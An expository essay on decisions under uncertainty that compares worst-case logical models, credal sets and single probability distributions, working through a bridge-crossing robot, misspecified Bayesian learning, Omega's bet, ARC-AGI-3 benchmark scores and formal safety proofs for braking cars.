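# Worst-Case Logical Models versus Probability Distributions for Decisions in New Situations

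## What is a worst-case logical model, and how does it differ from a probability distribution?

In a decision under uncertainty, an agent (a person, firm, robot or computer program) chooses between actions whose results it cannot foresee. To compare them, it needs a description of what might happen. The most common description is a probability distribution, which gives every possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, with all the numbers adding up to 1. Agents usually get these numbers by counting how often each outcome occurred in past data. A logical model, also called a nondeterministic model, lists the possible outcomes of each action but not how likely they are. For example, "a dropped glass may or may not break, but it will not float" is a small logical model.

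An agent with a probability distribution normally picks the action with the best average result. A logical model doesn't include probabilities, so an agent using one can't calculate an average and normally picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Statistics, economics and machine learning mostly use distributions, while program verification, control engineering and parts of robot planning rely on constraints and guarantees. An agent that knows the probabilities only roughly can use a set of distributions, which is an intermediate option. Which option works best depends largely on whether new situations resemble the data.

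### The bridge and the road

Suppose a delivery robot has to take a parcel across a river. The bridge takes 10 minutes, or 60 if it is raised for a ship. A road around the river always takes 25 minutes. The robot must commit to a route before it can see the bridge.

According to the robot's log, the bridge was raised on 5% of past days. If the robot treats that frequency as a probability, the expected time over the bridge is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 60 = 12.5 minutes, half the time by road, so it should cross. A logical model specifies only that the bridge may take 10 minutes or 60 and that the road takes 25. A robot with only this model compares the worst cases, 60 minutes by bridge and 25 by road, and takes the road.

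LaValle (2020), in *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, part of a textbook treatment of robot planning, compares two robots that differ in what they know about "nature", the field's name for everything outside the agent's control. LaValle assumes that both robots know the full set of things nature might do. The probabilistic robot has also been watching nature and collecting statistics. The nondeterministic robot says "I have no idea what nature will do", which overstates its ignorance, since it knows what is possible. All the information in a logical model lies in the outcomes it excludes. The model of the river, for example, excludes a three-hour crossing and a road that takes 26 minutes. A logical model that excluded nothing would give every action the same worst case, and so no basis for choosing between them.

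A logical model also differs from a uniform distribution, which treats all outcomes as equally likely. With no log, a designer might give "raised" and "down" a chance of one half each. The bridge's expected time is then 35 minutes, and the robot takes the road. But suppose the designer instead lists four outcomes: raised, down in sun, down under cloud, and down in rain. If these are equally likely, the chance that the bridge is raised is only one quarter. The expected time falls to 22.5 minutes and the robot crosses, although nobody has learned anything about the bridge. The worst case is 60 minutes under either description. LaValle allows the uniform distribution as an option when data are missing, but calls conclusions based on it dangerous.

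### Three decision rules

The symbol $a$ stands for an action, $s$ for a state of the world, and $v(a,s)$ for the value of taking $a$ when the state is $s$. For the robot, the value is minus the number of minutes it takes to arrive, so a higher value means an earlier arrival.

**Expected utility** weights each result by its probability $P(s)$ and picks the action with the highest average:

$$\max_a \ \sum_s P(s)\,v(a,s)$$

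**Maximin over possible outcomes** uses only the set $S(a)$ of states that the logical model allows after action $a$:

$$\max_a \ \min_{s \in S(a)} v(a,s)$$

**Maximin over expected values** takes a set $C$ of distributions, works out the average under each one, and judges the action by the lowest:

$$\max_a \ \min_{P \in C} \ \sum_s P(s)\,v(a,s)$$

"Maximin" is short for maximising the minimum. Engineers tend to count costs instead of values, so the same rule minimises the maximum cost and is called "minimax". *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey of the mathematics, presents all three rules in terms of costs. It calls the resulting problems stochastic programming, robust optimization and distributionally robust optimization. These names are more common in the engineering literature than the ones decision theorists use.

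Both maximin rules need an *uncertainty set*, the collection over which the agent takes the worst case. Its members can be single states ("raised", "down"), whole models of an environment, or distributions. Kuhn and colleagues reserve the term for sets of states and call a set of distributions an "ambiguity set", but the wider usage makes the rules easier to compare.

A *credal set* is a set of distributions that together represent one state of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee, in which each distribution is one member's opinion and the agent's belief is the committee as a whole. *Imprecise Probability I*, a short forum text, also requires the set to be convex and closed. Convex means that any weighted mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so a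 worst distribution exists. Neither condition changes what the worst-case agent does, since the average under a mixture always falls between the averages under the distributions being mixed.

An action's *lower expectation* is its smallest expected value under any distribution in the credal set. Maximin over expected values therefore means choosing the action with the highest lower expectation.

For the robot, suppose the chance $p$ of a raised bridge is known only to lie in some range. The expected time over the bridge is $10 + 50p$, which grows with $p$, so the worst expected time is at the top of the range. This is less than the road's 25 minutes only if the top of the range is below 0.3. If the robot is confident that $p$ lies between 0.02 and 0.15, the worst expected time is 17.5 minutes and it crosses. If the range runs from 0.02 to 0.4, the worst expected time is 30 minutes and the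 robot drives round, even though the bridge is faster on average for most values in the range.

The top of the range is the worst case here because a raised bridge is bad for anyone crossing. For an action that benefits from a raised bridge, such as a bet that a ship will arrive, the worst case is the bottom of the range. The worst distribution can therefore depend on the action, so a single pessimistic distribution cannot in general replace a credal set.

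The width of the set of distributions controls how cautious the agent is. If the set contains only one distribution, maximin over expected values becomes ordinary expected utility maximization. *Decision under Uncertainty* (Hill, 2018) treats the standard Bayesian agent as this special case. If the set contains every distribution over the states, the rule becomes maximin over possible outcomes, because some distribution puts all its weight on the worst outcome and no average can be worse than that.

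Between these extremes, a credal set can represent preferences that no single distribution can. Hill illustrates this with two urns of black and white balls. The agent knows that half the balls in one urn are black, but doesn't know the proportion in the other. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. An expected-utility agent cannot have both preferences, because preferring the known urn when black wins requires the chance of black in the unknown urn to be below one half, preferring it when white wins requires the same of white, and the two chances must add up to 1. Now take a credal set in which the chance of black in the unknown urn runs from 0.3 to 0.7. A bet that pays 1 on black from that urn has a lower expectation of 0.3, and so does the same bet on white, compared with 0.5 for either colour from the known urn. Whether it is sensible to choose this way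 is much disputed.

A credal set also contains more information than a list of ranges. In another urn example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 30 of 90 marbles are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing blue can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and so can the chance of drawing yellow, but the two add up to exactly 2/3 under every distribution in the set. An agent that stored only the two ranges would lose this constraint and might treat a bet on "blue or yellow" as far riskier than it is.

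*Regret* scores an agent after the fact by the gap between what it earned and what a stated benchmark policy would have earned. A regret figure means little without its benchmark. Over 100 days with the bridge raised on five, a robot that always takes the road spends 2,500 minutes, and one that always takes the bridge spends 1,250. The road robot's regret is therefore 1,250 minutes against the always-bridge benchmark. Against a robot that knew each morning whether the bridge was up, and so needed only 1,075 minutes, the road robot's regret is 1,425 minutes and the bridge robot's is 175.

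### What the agent can prove

An additional fact can make the worst-case robot less cautious. So far, the robot never crosses the bridge, even though the bridge is down on 19 days in 20. If the robot also knows that the bridge is never raised when its light is green, its logical model rules out the 60-minute crossing on a green light. The worst case over the bridge is then 10 minutes, so the worst-case robot crosses too.

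| What the agent knows | Figure it uses for the bridge (minutes) | Road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised on 5% of days | 12.5, expected | 25 | Bridge |
| Chance of raised between 0.02 and 0.15 | 17.5, worst expected | 25 | Bridge |
| Chance of raised between 0.02 and 0.4 | 30, worst expected | 25 | Road |
| May be raised or down | 60, worst outcome | 25 | Road |
| Light is green, and green rules out raised | 10, worst outcome | 25 | Bridge |

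If the light is green on nine days in ten, the worst-case robot crosses on those days, drives round on the others, and averages 11.5 minutes, with no trip longer than 25 minutes. A robot that follows the 5% figure and ignores the light averages 12.5 minutes. The comparison is a little unfair to expected utility, because a robot that had also logged the light would find the bridge raised on half of the days without green, expect crossing to take 35 minutes on those days, and follow the same policy as the worst-case robot. The two designs lead to different choices when the light is less informative. If it is green on only eight days in ten, the chance of a raised bridge on the other days is one quarter and the expected crossing time is 22.5 minutes, so the expected-utility robot crosses on those days while the worst-case robot still goes by road.

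The rule about the light is a different sort of claim from the 5% in the log, because counting days alone cannot establish it. Nine hundred green days with the bridge down are good evidence that the bridge is rarely up when the light is green. To conclude that it is never up, we need another reason, such as knowing that the wiring cuts the green lamp whenever the deck lifts. Unlike the 5% frequency, the rule can also be refuted by a single day, if the bridge is up while the light is green.

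### Where the ideas come from

The economist Frank Knight is usually credited with distinguishing chances an agent can measure from chances it cannot. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where the distribution of results over a group of similar instances is known, either by calculation, as with a perfect die, or from past statistics, as with building fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases too nearly unique for anyone to assemble such a group. Knight argued, for example, that a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory has no adequate collection of similar decisions to count. *Knightian uncertainty* now refers to uncertainty where an agent has no good grounds for assigning probabilities. Knight regarded the difference between risk and uncertainty as one of degree, with every gradation between a well-sorted class of fire risks and a wholly unique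 judgment.

Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty but did not propose a worst-case rule. He even thought that people treat the two the same way when only a single case is at stake. In his view, someone who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls would have to bet as though the chances of drawing either color were equal.

The rule came into statistics through Abraham Wald, who published a first version in 1939 and by 1945 had connected it with John von Neumann's theory of games. In his mature theory, *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), the experimenter knows only a class of distributions that contains the true distribution of the data. One of his examples is an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of goods with an unknown share $p$ of defective units. Accepting is better when $p$ is below some threshold and rejecting is better above it,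 much as the bridge is better below 0.3. A minimax solution is the procedure whose largest expected loss, over all the distributions in the class, is as small as possible. Later writers often attach Wald's name to maximin over possible outcomes, but Wald took the worst case over distributions.

Wald treated the problem as a game in which Nature picks the distribution and the experimenter picks the procedure. He thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" for the experimenter to act as if Nature were hostile, though he did not believe it was. He used the game to show that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax solution is also the best response, on average, to a *least favourable prior*, the probability distribution over states that makes the best achievable expected result lowest. In the river example, if the robot knows nothing about $p$, the least favourable values are all those from 0.3 upwards,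 where the best route takes 25 minutes. The worst-case robot takes the road, as would an expected-utility robot certain that the bridge is up on at least three days in ten.

Kuhn and colleagues trace the later history through several fields. In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand, an early case of maximin over expected values. Daniel Ellsberg popularised the two urns in 1961. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed replacing distributions with plain sets of possible parameters, and in 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out the theory of choice behind maximin over expected values. Researchers in robot planning developed similar models under different names. LaValle took the labels "nondeterministic" and "probabilistic" from earlier work by Erdmann, and noted that some authors call logical models "possibilistic",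 a good word that looks too much like "probabilistic".

### Three kinds of novelty

A situation can be unlike the training data in several ways, and they put different strains on the two kinds of model.

In the mildest kind of new situation, the same things happen as before but with different frequencies. Suppose a new shipping season begins and the bridge is up on 40% of days. The 5% from the log is now wrong, but the logical model is still true because it allowed for both a raised and a lowered bridge. A credal set is also still correct if its range for $p$ includes 0.4. In the probabilistic model, as LaValle states it, the robot assumes that nature will keep choosing as it did during the observed trials. Knight had already recognized that data cannot establish this assumption, and that trusting past proportions to hold in the future depends on a prior judgment about the causes at work.

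A situation can also be new because it combines familiar things in a new way. The robot may have crossed in fog, at night and with a heavy load, but never with all three at once. Knight thought most of the world's variety came from a limited number of properties combined in endlessly different ways. A table of frequencies has an empty cell for the new combination, so the robot must guess its value from neighbouring cells. The rule about the green light applies without any guess, because it has no exceptions for fog, darkness or load.

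The most severe case is an event that the model cannot represent. Knight's scheme included events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them could hardly be called an error of judgment. Suppose a flood has carried the bridge away. The distribution divides all its probability between a 10-minute crossing and a 60-minute one, and the logical model allows only the same two outcomes. Both depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, which is false here. If the signal lamp on the bank still shows green, the worst-case robot will set off for the missing bridge, because its model allows only a ten-minute crossing when the light is green.

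## What goes wrong when an agent relies on one distribution in a new situation?

Realizability can also fail in less dramatic situations than a flood. A standard Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment and a *prior*, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted the data well, but only within the list, so a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

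Suppose the delivery robot gets a report on the bridge every day and considers three hypotheses: the bridge is up on 5%, 20% or 40% of days. Its prior gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. In the new shipping season the true figure is 40%. After 50 reports, 20 of them with the bridge up, the robot gives the 40% hypothesis a probability of about 0.95. It now expects a crossing to take nearly 30 minutes, so it takes the road.

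If the 40% hypothesis is missing from the list, the model is misspecified, and the same 50 reports push almost all the probability onto 20%, the nearest remaining hypothesis. At 20% the expected crossing time is 20 minutes, so the robot crosses every day, but its trips actually average 30 minutes, five more than by road. Further reports only move more probability onto the wrong figure.

### What Bayesian learning guarantees

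The first robot's prior gave the true hypothesis a probability above zero, which game theorists call a grain of truth. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025), an introduction to the subject, cites a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins on the "merging of opinions", which says that the predictions of an agent with a grain of truth eventually match what happens, as long as the agent keeps to the same policy. This condition matters because a robot that always drives round and gets no reports will predict its road trips very well but may stay wrong about the bridge for ever.

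Without a grain of truth, a weaker guarantee survives. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, treat each hypothesis as an expert whom the agent trusts to some degree. If the prior gives hypothesis $h$ the probability $\pi(h)$, then

$$P(\text{data}) = \sum_{h'} \pi(h')\,P_{h'}(\text{data}) \ \ge\ \pi(h)\,P_h(\text{data}).$$

The agent's probability for everything it has seen is therefore at least $\pi(h)$ times the probability that expert $h$ gave. The agent's total log loss exceeds the expert's by at most $\log(1/\pi(h))$, however much data it sees. Both bounds hold even if no expert is right.

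The bound covers only how well an agent predicts compared with the experts on its list, and the agent usually needs more than that. Demski and Garrabrant list what can go wrong without realizability: the agent's probabilities can swing back and forth forever, they can fail to match real frequencies, estimates of an average can be arbitrarily bad, and the agent can misidentify what causes what. The robot that settled on 20% predicted about as well as the best hypothesis on its list but still took the wrong route every day.

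### A coin that defeats Laplace's rule

The obvious repair is a longer list. Laplace's rule of succession covers every frequency from 0 to 1 at once. It assumes that the events are independent, that they all have the same unknown chance, and that every value of this chance is equally likely at the start. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips of a coin, the probability of heads on the next flip is then

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

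The rule gives 21/52, or about 0.40, for a bridge that was up on 20 of 50 days, and the robot takes the road.

Gelb tests the rule on sequences that break its assumptions. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the forecast converges to 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best approximation a fixed chance allows. A problem arises when each run is twice as long as the one before (1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on).

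| Run just finished | Flips so far | Heads so far | Forecast for heads | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2 tails |
| 2 tails | 3 | 1 | 2/5 | 4 heads |
| 4 heads | 7 | 5 | 2/3 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 15 | 5 | 6/17 ≈ 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 31 | 21 | 2/3 | 32 tails |
| 32 tails | 63 | 21 | 22/65 ≈ 0.34 | 64 heads |

The forecast probability of heads returns to exactly 2/3 after every run of heads and falls towards 1/3 after every run of tails, so it never settles. At the end of each run, the forecast favours the side that has just been coming up, but the next run is all the other side. It takes more flips to switch each time. It still favours heads for the first 3 flips of the run of 8 tails, the first 11 of the run of 32, and the first 43 of the run of 128.

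The bounded-loss guarantee holds throughout, but it can be of little use. A forecaster loses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits when an event to which it gave probability $p$ happens. Over the first 127 flips, the best fixed forecast in hindsight loses about 116 bits, and Laplace's rule loses at most 7 more. Forecasting one half every time loses 127 bits. A forecaster that had spotted the doubling would lose almost nothing.

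How much this harms the agent depends on which bets it is offered. If it bet on every flip at even money, it would profit overall, because the forecast favours the right side on about two flips in three. If it were offered a bet only on the first flip of each new run, it would lose every time. Errors that are tolerable on average become ruinous when something in the environment selects the moments when the agent is wrong.

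### Why the list cannot hold the whole world

A designer could add a hypothesis about doubling runs, but some other sequence would defeat the new list. Gelb cites the "no-free-lunch" theorems of learning theory, which imply that no agent can treat all environments as equally possible, or even include them all. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, has the most ambitious list, with a prior that covers every environment a computer program could generate. Demski and Garrabrant explain that AIXI achieves this by being uncomputable, which makes it larger than any environment on its list. Even then, the known results on how well AIXI acts assume realizability, unlike those on how well it predicts.

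A real agent is part of its world and smaller than it, so a complete model of the world would have to contain a complete model of the agent. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism (a theory of learning with sets of distributions) with Alex Appel, gave two reasons why an agent can't have such a model of itself in an interview on the podcast AXRP. First, an agent that hears a prediction of its own behaviour can do the opposite. Second, an agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler to compute than the agent. An agent also can't have a complete model of anyone who can predict it. If Omega has a perfect model of Bob, Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, since that would include a perfect model of Bob.

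Kosoy allows that one can sometimes prove guarantees for a misspecified prior if the environment is ergodic, meaning roughly that it settles into stable long-run frequencies, but she thinks realistic environments aren't. Demski and Garrabrant note that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions but be able to work out only a few of their consequences. In one sense, such an agent's hypotheses include the truth, but it can't use Bayes' rule in the normal way because the rule requires each hypothesis to come with its predictions worked out.

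A reader of Gelb's text raised a sharper objection: learning may not require an agent to compute its hypotheses at all. Suppose a learner must work out which of two functions it is observing. One gives the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to each other, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But if the learner asks about a network in which all $n$ points are linked to each other, the first function gives $n$ and the second gives 1, so one question is enough to tell them apart. A reply in the same discussion accepted the example but called such cases contrived. It said it seems implausible that people could actually write down a list of hypotheses that an agent could feasibly learn from and that contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right, though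 it leaves open how good an inexact description can be.

### Omega's bet

In Gelb's second example, an agent, Bob, faces a predictor, Omega. There are two yes-no questions, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. Omega chooses which one to ask. Bob may bet on yes, bet on no or refuse. He gains 1.1 if he is right and loses 1 if he is wrong. Omega knows the true answers and can foresee how Bob would respond to each question.

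Bob is a Bayesian with a single distribution over the true answers and Omega's choice. He also makes a normal assumption about causes: what he says does not influence what is true. If he thinks Omega picks at random, he has an even chance on either question and expects 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 per round, so he bets. But Omega asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob escapes only if he would be right on both, which has a probability of 1/4. His real expected payoff is

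$$\tfrac14 \times 1.1 - \tfrac34 \times 1 = -0.475.$$

Gelb calls this a Dutch book, which usually means a set of bets that look fair but guarantee a loss. The term is a little strong here, since Bob still wins one round in four and loses only on average.

Bob can't fix this by choosing a better distribution while he keeps his assumption about causes. Either "yes" or "no" is correct for any question he hears, so his probabilities for the two add up to 1 and at least one of them is a half or more. By his own calculation, a bet on that answer is worth at least 0.05, so he will conclude that he should bet under any distribution that keeps the assumption.

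Ingrid, the other agent in the example, has a credal set. It contains every joint distribution in which the four combinations of true answers are equally likely, with any rule at all for how Omega picks the question. Suppose she plans to say yes to both. One member of her set looks like this:

| True answers (first, second) | Probability | Omega asks | Payoff of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 1/4 | Either | +1.1 |
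| Yes, no | 1/4 | Second | −1 |
| No, yes | 1/4 | First | −1 |
| No, no | 1/4 | Either | −1 |

The expected payoff is −0.475. If Ingrid plans to say no to both questions, her expected payoff under this distribution is +0.575, but the set also contains a distribution in which Omega picks the questions whose answer is yes, and under that one it is −0.475. For each of the four ways of answering, some distribution in the set gives an expected payoff of −0.475. Refusing is worth 0 under every distribution in the set, so it has the highest lower expectation and Ingrid declines.

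Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a natural objection with Kosoy: a Bayesian could average over all the distributions in the set and use the result. Kosoy replied with the example of a hypothesis that every second bit in a stream is zero, with nothing specified about the other bits. A set of distributions can express exactly that, but any average over the set also assigns definite probabilities to the other bits, which the agent has no basis for. In Omega's game, an agent that uses the average still bets, because the average is itself a single distribution.

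The better Bayesian reply is to give up the assumption about causes. Bob could adopt a prior in which Omega's choice depends on Bob's own answers. He would then expect to hear a question he will get wrong, if there is one, whatever he plans to say. He calculates an expected utility of −0.475 for every plan and refuses, as Ingrid does, so expected utility reasoning does not itself force the loss. Bob needs only the rough hypothesis that he wins a quarter of the time whatever he says, not a perfect model of Omega.

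Gelb replies that this commits Bob to an odd causal structure, though how odd depends on when Bob decides. If he fixes both answers in advance, they affect Omega's choice through Omega's forecast, which is ordinary cause and effect. If he decides only after hearing the question, the true answer is already settled, yet he must believe it is yes with probability 1/4 if he says yes and 3/4 if he says no, as though his words could change it. Ingrid avoids this problem because her set already includes every way Omega's choice might be correlated with the true answer.

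The case for Ingrid also depends on Omega being able to predict the answers. Suppose either player hears the question and then answers by tossing a coin that Omega can't predict. The answer is then right half the time under every distribution in the credal set. The bet is therefore worth 0.05 in the worst case as well as on average, so a worst-case agent with such a coin should accept it.

### When the data fit two models equally well

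An agent can run into trouble without an opponent as extreme as Omega, even when the truth is on its list of possibilities. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease whose outcome also depends on blood pressure. The AI has learned exactly how each treatment works out among its patients. It then meets new patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at the good level.

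The example has five equally common types of patient, two of which naturally have good blood pressure. Causal models A and B give the same outcomes for both treatments in every type at its natural pressure. They give different outcomes for the three types without naturally good pressure once the second drug has improved it. In model A, treatment 0 then fails for all three and treatment 1 works for two of them. In model B, treatment 0 works for all three and treatment 1 works for none.

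| | Success rate in the data (both models) | With the second drug, model A | With the second drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

More data of the same kind can't help, because no patient in the data has had their pressure changed. A Bayesian who starts with even odds on the two models still has even odds after a million patients. The choice of treatment then depends entirely on the prior. Treatment 1 has the higher expected success rate if model A's probability is above 0.4, and treatment 0 does if it is below. Two designers with the same records and slightly different priors could recommend opposite treatments, and the records wouldn't show which of them was wrong.

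Bellot and colleagues describe this as a problem for an outsider predicting what an AI will do, but the AI faces the same problem when it has to choose. They calculate that, across all the causal models that fit the data, the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 can be anything from −0.4 to +0.8. The same reasoning gives success rates of 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0 and 0.4 to 1 for treatment 1. Each range is 0.6 wide, which is the share of patients whose blood pressure the drug changes, so a drug that affected fewer people would make both ranges narrower. A maximin agent chooses treatment 1 because its lowest possible success rate is 0.4, compared with 0.2 for treatment 0. The agent doesn't need a prior to make this choice, but if model B is true, it has given up a treatment that works twice as often.

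The doctors in this story could give the second drug to a few patients with poor blood pressure and see which treatment works. An agent that can easily run such experiments may not need a guarantee in advance.

### How learned systems do on unfamiliar tasks

These arguments show that a learner can lack a guarantee of doing well in a new situation, but they don't show that it is likely to fail. The best evidence that learned systems often do fail comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the non-profit ARC Prize launched in March 2026. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trial and error. Ordinary people can solve all the games.

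The first ARC-AGI-3 scores were close to zero, with 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By July, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 had reached 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. The same table lists GPT-6 Astra under September 2, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its score on the Standard harness as 62.7%. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, with only the notes the model chooses to keep.

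Astra scored 99.9%, but on a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves a model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes the two harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already attributed a threefold gain for Sol to the same kind of change. The *Results* table also lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on November 17, but it doesn't name the harness, and its GPT-6 figure comes from the Provider Adapter. The latest clearly comparable score is therefore 62.7%, which is still a large rise in six months.

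ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into a compact symbolic model, with the mechanics written as logical rules. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it responded to a maze with guards by writing a program for navigation, then others for combat and moving patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with what it observed. That script is a simple *model monitor*, a runtime check that reports when events contradict the agent's model. A system trained on data had, in effect, built and tested a logical model of an unfamiliar world, which counts against any argument that learned systems are limited to the frequencies in their training data.

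A benchmark score is an average over a sample of tasks. Suppose a system solves 100 out of 100 new games drawn at random from one source. A system that fails 3% of such games would have about a 5% chance of the same perfect result, so the test can't rule out a failure rate of 3%. The test also gives no bound on the failure rate for games from another source. ARC Prize says that its games have deterministic rules and fixed goals, and that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. A bad move also does little harm in these games, since the player can learn from it and only has to make some extra moves.

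Mistakes matter more in physical tasks. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a test in which nine AI models controlled a simulated humanoid robot in scenes that differed from their practice runs. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, completing 61 of 100 attempts. Much of the difficulty was in grasping objects, so the result doesn't cleanly measure how well the models handle new situations. In a separate experiment, the robot had to handle a dish that the models had been told was fragile. Seven of the nine models, including Astra, broke it at least once.

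## How can an agent prove an action safe in every world its model allows?

A robot that breaks one dish in a hundred may still get the top score on a benchmark. If even one breakage is unacceptable, its designer needs an argument that covers every possible outcome of each action, including outcomes that never occurred in testing. The simplest such arguments come from automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions from a description of their effects.

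### Plans that succeed whatever happens

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) describes a café robot that can pick up an item if its arm is empty, its battery has charge and it is standing where the item is. Afterwards, either the robot is holding the item or its battery is flat. The model gives no probability for either effect.

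Planners classify plans by how much they guarantee. A *weak* plan may reach the goal. A *strong* plan reaches it whatever effects occur. A *strong cyclic* plan may repeat steps, but it reaches the goal as long as every possible effect of an action eventually occurs if the agent keeps trying. If the café robot can't recharge, picking up the cup is only a weak plan. If it can recharge on the spot, it can do so and try again whenever the battery goes flat. This plan is strong cyclic but not strong, because the model allows the battery to go flat on every attempt.

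Researchers call the extra assumption "fairness". It adds a little probability to a logical model. If every attempt has at least some fixed chance of success, however small, endless failure has probability zero. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) compares a strong cyclic plan to a winning strategy against nature, and a strong plan to a winning strategy against an adversary, which could drain the battery every time.

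A planner can find a strong plan by working backwards from the goal. It starts with the set of goal states. It then adds every state that has an action that can only lead to states already in the set, and records that action. It repeats this step until the set includes the agent's starting state or stops growing. According to *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011), this method always finds a strong plan if one exists. If an agent values reaching the goal at 1 and anything else at 0, a strong plan is a maximin plan, since its worst possible result is 1.

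### Reading a safety formula

A planner can search backwards through a few thousand states, but a moving car has infinitely many possible positions and speeds. *Differential dynamic logic* replaces the search with a proof. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, introduces this logic, which he developed for machines that combine computer decisions with physical motion. A typical safety claim has the form

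$$\varphi \to [\alpha^*]\,\psi.$$

Here $\varphi$ describes the starting conditions, $\alpha$ is one round of the system's behaviour, and $\psi$ is the safety condition. The star means the round may repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The whole formula means that if $\varphi$ is true at the start, $\psi$ will be true however long the system runs and however each uncertain step turns out. For a car, the claim might be that if it starts with enough room to stop, it will never hit the obstacle ahead.

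Each round usually has two parts. First the controller picks an action, such as braking, or accelerating if the car passes some test. Then the car's position and speed change according to differential equations. The proof covers every permitted action the controller could pick and every length of round within the time limit.

A finite proof can cover infinitely many runs if it uses a *loop invariant*, a condition that is true after each round if it was true before. The prover must show that $\varphi$ implies the invariant, that every round preserves it, and that it implies $\psi$. Platzer's group built KeYmaera X, a program that checks such proofs. Its users have verified controllers for ground robots and railways, and the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X.

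A controller that forbids every action satisfies the formula trivially, because the formula covers only runs that can happen. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) therefore also require a proof that at least one action is always available.

### How much room a car needs to stop

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and its brakes deliver at least 5 m/s², which means they take at least 5 m/s off its speed every second. At speed $v$ and braking rate $B$, the car stops in $v/B$ seconds. Its average speed while braking is $v/2$, so it covers

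$$\frac{v}{2}\times\frac{v}{B}=\frac{v^2}{2B},$$

which is 400/10 = 40 m.

The car's computer makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. Before it lets the car accelerate at 2 m/s², it has to account for a full 0.1 seconds of acceleration, because it can't brake until the next decision. In that time the car travels 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m and reaches 20.2 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 20.2²/10 = 40.8 m, so the car needs 42.8 m in total.

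With acceleration $A$, a cycle of length $T$ and a distance $d$ to the obstacle, the car may accelerate only if

$$vT+\tfrac12AT^2+\frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}\le d.$$

Feng and colleagues give the same condition for a train that has to stop before the end of its assigned stretch of track. If we multiply out the square, it becomes

$$\frac{v^2}{2B}+\Big(1+\frac{A}{B}\Big)\Big(vT+\tfrac12AT^2\Big)\le d.$$

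The first term is the 40 m the car needs anyway. The second is the extra distance it needs if it accelerates for one more cycle, 1.4 × 2.01 = 2.8 m.

The loop invariant is $v^2/2B\le d$, which means the car can still stop in time. It holds at the start by assumption. Braking preserves it, because every metre the car travels shortens $d$ by a metre and the stopping distance by at least a metre. Accelerating preserves it too, because the car accelerates only when the test shows that it will still be able to stop after the cycle. Since $v^2/2B$ is never negative, $d$ can't be negative either, so the car never passes the obstacle. The proof doesn't use the probabilities of different braking strengths, since better brakes than the model requires only leave more room.

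On ice, the brakes may deliver only 3 m/s². At that rate, the car needs 400/6 = 66.7 m to stop, and if it starts braking with 40 m left, it hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover this case because it applies only to cars whose brakes deliver at least 5 m/s².

| Braking the model guarantees | Room needed to stop at once | Room needed to accelerate for one more cycle |
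|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 40.0 m | 42.8 m |
| 3 m/s² | 66.7 m | 70.0 m |

A designer could assume 3 m/s² from the start. The proof would then also cover ice, but on dry days the car would have to stop accelerating 27 m earlier than necessary.

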